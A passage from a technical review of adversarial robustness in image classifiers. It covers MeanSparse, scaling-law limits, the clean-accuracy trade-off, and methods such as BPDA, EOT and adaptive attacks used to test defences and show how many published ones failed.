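Even training on 50 million generated images does not fully prevent robust overfitting. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked the CIFAR-10 network from Wang and colleagues using Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Under this attack, the network's accuracy was 94.69% on the training images but only 73.45% on the test images.

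A diffusion model can also guide training directly. Its internal features capture what a picture shows, because removing noise requires this, and they depend less on fine detail than an ordinary classifier's features. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of the gain from generated images. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

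### Better networks and MeanSparse

Changes to the network's design have usually brought smaller gains on CIFAR-10. A modified WideResNet raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. Design seems to matter more on ImageNet. Some modern networks begin by cutting the image into patches and processing each one separately. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that a minor change made such networks significantly more robust. They replaced the first stage with a few ordinary convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image.

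MeanSparse, the method from Amini and colleagues, changes a network after training has finished. Each channel in a network (the output of one filter) has a typical value, and most of its values lie close to that. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little useful information but give an attacker room to work. The method has three steps:

1. Run all the training images through the finished network, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel just before every activation function (the simple non-linear step that follows a layer).
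2. Choose a threshold α, typically around 0.2.
3. From then on, replace any value within ασ of μ with μ itself, and leave all other values alone.

If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an α of 0.2 turns every value between 0.9 and 1.1 into 1.0. An attack that moves a value from 0.95 to 1.05 then has no effect.

On the best CIFAR-10 network of the time, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points. On the best ImageNet network, it raised robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%. MeanSparse's pass over the training images took under two minutes for two large CIFAR-10 networks and about an hour and a half for the ImageNet ones. The method works only on a network that is already hardened; an ordinary network with MeanSparse still had practically no robust accuracy at 4/255.

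One reason to be cautious about these gains is that MeanSparse masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, because the gradient is zero inside the flattened range. They ran two checks on a small network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse with an α of 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that tries to avoid changes MeanSparse would block, and it reduced accuracy to 53.56%, compared with 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse. Most of the gain remained, but the adaptive attack still relied on gradients that pass through the flattened ranges, so an attack that substitutes a useful slope there would be a harder test.

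The table shows how scores under AutoAttack have risen on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most entries also changed the network or the training schedule, so the steps are not controlled comparisons.

| Year | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | Augmentation, averaging, a million generated images | 88.50% | 64.58% |
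| 2023 | Better diffusion model | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Larger network and several hundred million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |

### The best current scores

MeanSparse networks held first place in all four leaderboard settings when Bunzel analysed them in July 2026:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
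|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

RobustBench records the lowest robust accuracy reported for a model, whether from AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, so a score can fall later. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness.

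Two results outside the leaderboard are higher than its best. The coupled-oscillator network that Habibi and colleagues tested reached 76.63% on CIFAR-10, but it still needs to be tested with attacks designed for it. The advance on ImageNet is much larger. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used their method, AdvXL, to train a billion-parameter network on more than a billion captioned web images. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, nearly nine points above the leaderboard's best. They measured this with AutoAttack on 5,000 images, as the leaderboard does. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, according to their published model list.

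AdvXL makes training on this scale feasible by doing most of it on shrunken images with a one-step attack. A short final stage uses full-sized images and three attack steps. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut that stage's computation by three quarters. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.0 points. The billion-parameter network also did well against attacks it had never trained on, with 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

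### How far more computation can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computation alone could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, from crude to very realistic. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images:

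L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as it is trained on more images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better images lower both B and E. The formula also predicted results for two sets of generated images left out of the fit.

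With good images, N and D should increase at about the same rate under the law. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and the smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Smaller networks also take less computation to run, and halving the recommended size requires only about 10% more training computation for the same result.

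They then trained their largest network, which reached 73.71% before MeanSparse. According to the paper, training used 500 million samples and 300 million unique generated images. It took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A separate network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%, so CIFAR-10's own photographs help but are not essential.

The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

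This is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method. It shows that simply enlarging the 2024 method is impractical, but it is weak evidence about better methods. MeanSparse, for example, gained 1.57 points with almost no extra training computation. The CIFAR-10 plateau also doesn't carry over directly to ImageNet, where AdvXL's result suggests that larger networks and datasets still bring large gains.

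More data without adversarial training gives much weaker protection. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks did not use the models' weights and made visible changes, such as geometric patterns over the picture, altered objects, blur and artistic styles. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. Based on the fitted trend, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the success rate by about 13.5 points, about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

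The two effects are hard to separate because the larger networks usually had more data. Careful selection of training images also mattered. The attacks caused the most robust model, DINOv2-G, to misclassify only 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly, and two models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better. These figures can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attacks had no norm limit and didn't search for the worst change to each image. They are more relevant to the upload filter, whose users are likely to crop, blur and decorate pictures.

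### Do robust models see as people do?

If robust accuracy can't pass 90%, the limit lies in either the networks or the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their record network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had changed the picture so that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as when a horse now looked like another animal.

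If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the scaling law levels off. GPT-4's would be 85.31%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The human trial supports the view that 100% is the wrong target for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and the close match with the scaling law may be partly luck. They labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, roughly 25% below their score on the unaltered versions, which means they got more than one in ten of the unaltered versions wrong too. Some of the missing ten points come from photographs that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even when unaltered.

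Attacks on a robust network can fool people, which suggests that people and the network rely on similar features. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested how far this similarity goes in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Using an image generator, they searched for pictures on which any two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one network classified as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

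Each network agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of choices, no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because on every picture exactly one of the two networks matches a given person's choice. The informative result is that none of the four stood out. A network that drew the line between classes where people do would have scored around 85% and pushed the others below 50%.

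A fairer comparison involved 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. Their classifications matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people more often. Adversarial training constrains a network's classifications only close to real photographs, and these pictures were not close to any. A defender whose attackers may submit strange but recognisable images can't rely on a leaderboard score to predict how the model will classify them.

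### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a hardened network's clean accuracy without giving that of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel supplied that comparison for 184 of the 186 leaderboard networks, using published scores for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The middle column includes only hardened networks that could be compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

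| Setting | Same or similar design | Same design only | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The 17.47-point loss for CIFAR-100 is probably an overestimate. Bunzel gives a loss of 20.21 points for the top network, which has 75.13% clean accuracy. This implies that a similar ordinary network would score 95.34%, but Bunzel uses that same score for the same design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The 13.96-point loss from exact matches is a safer estimate, although it is based on only ten networks.

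Other biases make the loss look smaller. Bunzel compares some very large hardened networks with smaller ordinary ones, and some hardened networks were trained on extra images that the ordinary ones lacked. Training the same network with and without adversarial training avoids these problems. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three ImageNet networks and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

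The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. But the ten most robust networks in each setting still trail the best ordinary one by an average of 5.7 to 21.2 points, depending on the setting.

### When a robust model pays off

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average robust network has 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Adding back the 7.59 points gives 95.08% for a similar ordinary network. Assume that the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, that all errors cost the same, and that a share p of the inputs are attacks. The robust network makes more errors on the unaltered inputs and fewer on the attacked ones, and the two effects balance when

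(1 − p) × 7.59 = p × 53.44

This gives p = 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12.4%. If 124 out of 1,000 images were attacked, each network would classify about 833 correctly. The robust network does better only if more images are attacked. Few systems face attacks on one input in eight, so if all errors are equally harmful, most defenders are better off keeping the ordinary network.

Errors rarely cost the same, though. If an error caused by an attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44c):

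| Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 58.7% |
| Equal | 12.4% |
| 10 times | 1.4% |
| 100 times | 0.14% |

Suppose one in every thousand parts the factory camera inspects is a disguised reject. A robust network would be worth using only if passing such a part cost about 140 times as much as an ordinary mistake, which is possible for an aircraft component but unlikely for a door handle. Better robust networks break even when a smaller share of images is attacked. The top MeanSparse network is 5.9 points less accurate on unattacked images than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack. If all mistakes cost the same, it breaks even when about 7.3% of images are attacked.

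The calculation assumes that each attacker tries only once with a given image. Users of the upload filter can keep trying, and the average robust network has only about a 0.2% chance of stopping ten independent attacks in a row. The robust network then helps mainly by making each success take more time and resources, which the formula doesn't count. The figures also apply only to attacks within the budget. The robust network may gain nothing against cropping or blurring and still lose the 7.59 points.

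### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is inherent in the problem. They used an invented task with two classes, +1 and −1. One input is a strong clue that equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. The others are weak clues, each equal to a tiny multiple of the correct class plus a lot of random noise.

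A classifier can average 10,000 weak clues, each with a mean of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but averaging reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 can turn +0.03 into −0.03, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. The same shift can't turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the strong clue is 95% reliable, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

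The proof is sound, but it applies to real photographs only if they, like the invented task, contain useful information that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on fragile features suggest that they do, at least for today's networks. But people recognise photographs accurately, and most changes of this size don't fool them, so the photographs must also contain enough robust information for high accuracy.

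In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues replied that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes partly from how researchers define robustness. They objected to training a network to give the same probabilities everywhere within the budget. The true probabilities can change a little as an image changes, so a network whose output stays constant must be slightly wrong somewhere. They proposed measuring error against the correct probabilities for each altered image.

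Experiments also suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Between 2017 and 2024, the record network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 31 points, and its clean accuracy also rose, by about six. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate copies of a network for clean and attacked images and combines their weights. On ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points.

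*RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training at a very small budget, 0.5/255, improved the clean accuracy of transformers, a newer type of network, but reduced that of convolutional networks. At the usual budgets, no leaderboard network matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary one. Some loss may be unavoidable at these budgets, but nobody has shown how much.

### Combining two classifiers

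A defender can also take a weighted average of the probabilities from an ordinary network and a robust one. Suppose the ordinary network has a weight of 0.4 and the robust one 0.6. On an unaltered but difficult photograph of a cat, the robust network might give "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.35, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 0.99. The average is about 0.61 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog", so the combined prediction is correct even though the robust network's was wrong.

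Under attack, the ordinary network may put all its probability on "dog". The combination still outputs "cat" if the robust network's probability for "cat" exceeds its probability for "dog" by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the combination outputs "cat". If it gives them 0.70 and 0.20, the combination outputs "dog", even though the robust network was right.

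MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, reduces this problem. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. MixedNUTS increases that difference before averaging, so the result more often follows the robust network when it is right and the ordinary network when the robust one is wrong. It needs no further training. Of the 98 networks that Bunzel compared on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it came closest to the best ordinary one, losing 4.27 points.

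The combination runs two networks on every image, which may be too slow for a camera on a fast production line. Its robustness depends on the robust network staying confident under attack, so a tester should attack the combined output directly and try to lower that confidence.

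## Testing whether a defence works, and why most have failed

A defence has to be tested by attacking the whole system, so a defender who combines two classifiers has to attack the combination. Many published defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with unsuitable attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from published defences, reports that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The most common cause of false claims of robustness is gradient masking.

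### Gradient masking

Like defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients hides the slope from the attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on) before the classifier sees the image. Plotted against the original value, the rounded value forms a staircase, with zero slope everywhere except at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so the gradient with respect to the image is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

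Rounding pixel values does not make the classifier safer. Moving a pixel value from 0.49 to 0.51, a change of about five grey levels, makes the rounded value jump from 0.43 to 0.57. An attacker who can find such jumps can change the rounded input by several times the perturbation budget.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this:

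- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some step has no useful slope or the arithmetic loses precision.
- Stochastic gradients change on every run, because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a chain, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Designers often mask gradients by accident. In one defence, the code applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but lose precision in a computer. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Li and others showing that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, also masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

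### Two standard remedies

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's remedy for a blocked step is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, so it always works with the true output. On the backward pass, it replaces the blocked step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding, JPEG compression and noise removal all return something close to the original image, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the attack uses

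∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses it to update the uncleaned image. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well works much worse, because the attack then targets a different model from the one being defended.

The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws before each step:

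∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random change that the defence makes, and t₁ to tₙ are separate draws of it. Averaging 40 draws makes the random error about six times smaller than using one draw, but takes 40 times as much computation.

Attacks on some defences need both remedies. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With BPDA alone, the network kept 35% accuracy. When they also averaged over 40 random deletions at every step, it kept 15%.

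An attack on a randomised defence has to do its averaging at each step. Mixup Inference, for example, blends each image with randomly chosen others. Its designers ran several attacks separately and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Averaging the perturbations from failed attacks rarely produces one that works. Tramèr and colleagues sent the gradient through the blending at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

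### A procedure for judging a claim

A tester needs the defence's code and trained weights, because the code often differs from the published description in ways that matter. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Restate the threat model. Write down the dataset, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, in a form that a test can contradict, such as "90% accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 against an attacker who has the weights". If the defence is random, assume that the attacker knows how it makes its random choices but not what they will be. Don't accept limits on computing time, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.
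2. Run AutoAttack, using its version for randomised models where necessary. Then give the gradient attacks more steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
3. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit at all, an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so any remaining accuracy means that the attack is failing.
4. Compare white-box attacks with weaker ones. PGD should beat the one-step attack, Square Attack, images transferred from another model, and a random search of 100,000 points within the budget. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading.
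5. Write an adaptive attack. If the designers then change the defence, write a new one.
6. Combine the results image by image, and count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy could leave as little as 20% together, if they succeed on different images.

Steps 3 and 4 take little work and have exposed several defences. The paper proposing an ensemble based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and cited the decline to that level as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy should have fallen much further, because that budget is enough to turn every picture solid grey. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, failed the comparison between attacks. Its accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack in the original paper, but 67% on adversarial images made for another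 hardened network.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that the warning signs may not cover every case, and Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published tests of one detector that later failed completely.

Poor attack settings can also inflate a score with no masking at all. One ensemble of networks, trained to disagree about the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at the small ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The original tests used only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit:

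| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The original evaluation included many attacks, but three were close variants of one another, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

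### Writing an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent and adding complexity only when the simple attack fails. Most of the work goes into the loss function, which has to measure progress towards a successful attack. If the loss can rise without bringing the attack closer to success, even an attack that maximises it perfectly may fail.

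Their attack on the detector from "The Odds are Odd" is a good example. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change, on the assumption that noise hardly affects the logits of a real photograph but shifts those of an adversarial example. "The Odds are Odd" reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues first asked why existing attacks were so easy to detect. PGD pushes the score of the wrong class abnormally high, so adding noise lowers it. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops just across the boundary between two classes, where noise can easily move the image back to its original class. A successful attack would therefore have to produce images that the classifier labels with ordinary confidence and that resist noise about as well as ordinary images do.

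They achieved this by copying the logits of a real photograph. For each image x, they picked an unaltered photograph x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z stands for the full list of logits. The altered image then gets nearly the same scores as a genuine photograph of the wrong class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the honest images it flags by mistake.

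Complicated defences often depend mostly on one part. One defence, called a generative classifier, used three networks and added up four scores for each class, with random sampling throughout. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four scores and found that only one differed much between classes. Running PGD on that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They also noticed that the MNIST version's randomness made it misclassify the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone who can resubmit a picture can exploit this. At a 5% failure rate, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one error, so a randomised model would be a poor choice for the upload filter described earlier.

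An attack that uses an unsuitable loss can make even a sound design look better than it is. One defence used a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, although raising one is enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one target class at a time, with the defence set to reject 5% of clean images, and reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

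They stopped there because doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and nothing in the design suggested masked gradients. This is a judgement, since only the certified methods can rule out a better attack.

### The record from 2016 to 2020

Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke by working with logits, set the pattern for later failures. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attacker can make the gradient usable again even more simply, by dividing the inflated logits by a large constant.

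In their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods meant to detect and reject adversarial examples. At that time, almost nobody tested a new defence with an attack designed for it.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training. One of these, the network from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack, which did not contradict the original claim.

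By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and got around all of them using existing techniques. They contacted the designers of each defence beforehand. One group did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

The table shows some results from the two studies, at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. All are for CIFAR-10 except random resizing, which is for ImageNet.

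| Defence | Retested | Reported accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards a more probable one | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |
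| Mixup Inference | 2020 | 57% | 43.9% |

The designers of random resizing considered an attack that allows for many possible sizes and positions, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500 combinations, and expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of them at each step. The attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

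k-Winners Take All destroys gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps about when the image changes by even 0.1%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps.

Adding one of these defences to adversarial training can make the result worse than adversarial training alone. With thermometer encoding added, accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone in the same tests. With ME-Net added, it was 32%, compared with over 40%. Adversarial training depends on finding the worst perturbation, and if the added defence blocks the training attack, the network never learns from the images a better attack would find. Anyone who adds a component should therefore compare the result with adversarial training alone.

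In the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that the thirteen defences had failed in the same way as earlier ones, even though their designers argued at length that they had avoided gradient masking. Carlini gave three reasons. Good tests are difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Each leading conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the available experts to review. And researchers who break their own defence after six months of work have nothing to publish. Carlini also thought that reviewers encouraged exaggerated claims by expecting defences to work under every threat model, and wanted conferences to accept honest papers on narrower threat models.

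### Cleaning the image with compression or diffusion

Many defenders would prefer to leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image first. This needs no retraining and often works against an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning step, but a fair test has to assume that the attacker knows.

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which might include the perturbation. Guo and colleagues proposed it as a defence in 2018, along with reducing the number of colours, cropping, and two stronger methods that rebuild parts of the picture. The strongest kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in their tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA against JPEG compression and colour reduction, and added EOT where the defence was random. At the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to zero, and the attackers could choose which wrong label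 the classifier gave every time. Researchers have since written a version of JPEG with usable gradients, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA's approximation.

Feature squeezing also simplifies the image, for example by using fewer colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels. It then compares the classifier's answers for the original and simplified versions, and flags the image if they differ too much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) used small perturbations to defeat the individual squeezing methods, the combined detector, and an ensemble of other detectors. It concluded that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one.

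Diffusion purification is a more powerful way to clean an image. It adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step and recover a natural-looking image. An attacker has to compute gradients through many random steps, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. Early tests therefore used approximate gradients and few random draws.

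The first well-known version, by Nie and colleagues in 2022, has a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and Kim later defeated it. Lee and Kim then proposed an improved version with a reported 70.47%, but tested it only with the attack that had broken the first one. According to Talluri, in work presented in 2025, Kassis and others computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples, and the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Talluri adds that a second group independently confirmed this. A defender should not rely on the figures of about 70% that still appear in comparisons.

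### Realistic compression

Räber and colleagues found that cleaning images with neural compression is much harder to attack when the program is designed to make the restored image look like a real photograph. Programs designed only to keep the restored image close to the original tend to blur it. If the compressed file no longer contains the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a program designed for realism generates plausible leaves instead.

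They placed several compression programs in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers and attacked the whole system. They tried standard white-box PGD, and BPDA with both the identity function and a neural network trained to imitate the compressor. They also attacked the compressor directly, looking for changes that would make it distort the picture, and used gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under the most effective attack on each program.

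| Compression | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC, a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

CRDR is the most informative case because it is a single program with an adjustable realism setting. Turning realism up more than doubled accuracy at 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, as expected. Räber and colleagues conclude from further tests that gradient masking does not explain the improvement.

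The protection is only partial, though. CRDR's 34.5% accuracy under attack at 4/255 is slightly above the 31% that free adversarial training gave a ResNet-50 in 2020, and far below the leaderboard's best of 62.12%. With a vision transformer as the classifier, CRDR's accuracy under attack was only 28.3%.

The tests could also have used stronger attacks. All the adaptive attacks build on PGD, by default with only ten steps, and the ensemble described above shows how much that can matter. The table reports the best single attack for each program, so the figures could be lower still if an image counted as lost whenever any attack succeeded. Realistic compression is worth testing as an addition to a hardened classifier, but the evidence doesn't yet support using it as a replacement for one.

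### Detectors

A detector lets the system refuse an image instead of classifying it correctly, but the attacker only has to add a second aim, which is to evade the detector while fooling the classifier. Combining the two aims in one loss is difficult because the optimisation may make progress on one at the expense of the other. The attacker can avoid this problem by copying the internal features or logits of a genuine photograph, since any measurement the detector makes on them will look normal. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) presents a version of PGD designed to evade detectors.

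Some detectors fail even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. One such detector measures how far an image lies from its neighbours in the network's internal representation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that it missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. On the website in the earlier example, a detector that rejects 5% of unaltered images would block 50,000 of every million that users upload. The tester should first set an acceptable false-alarm rate, then count the defence as failing on an image if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector lets it through.

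### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues described a network of coupled oscillators. Each unit behaves like a small rotating pointer that neighbouring units pull into line, so a change that affects only a few units may fade instead of spreading. The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then trains on ordinary labelled images. It uses neither adversarial training nor cleaning, and training it took about 358 times less computation than training the 73.71% network by Bartoldson and colleagues.

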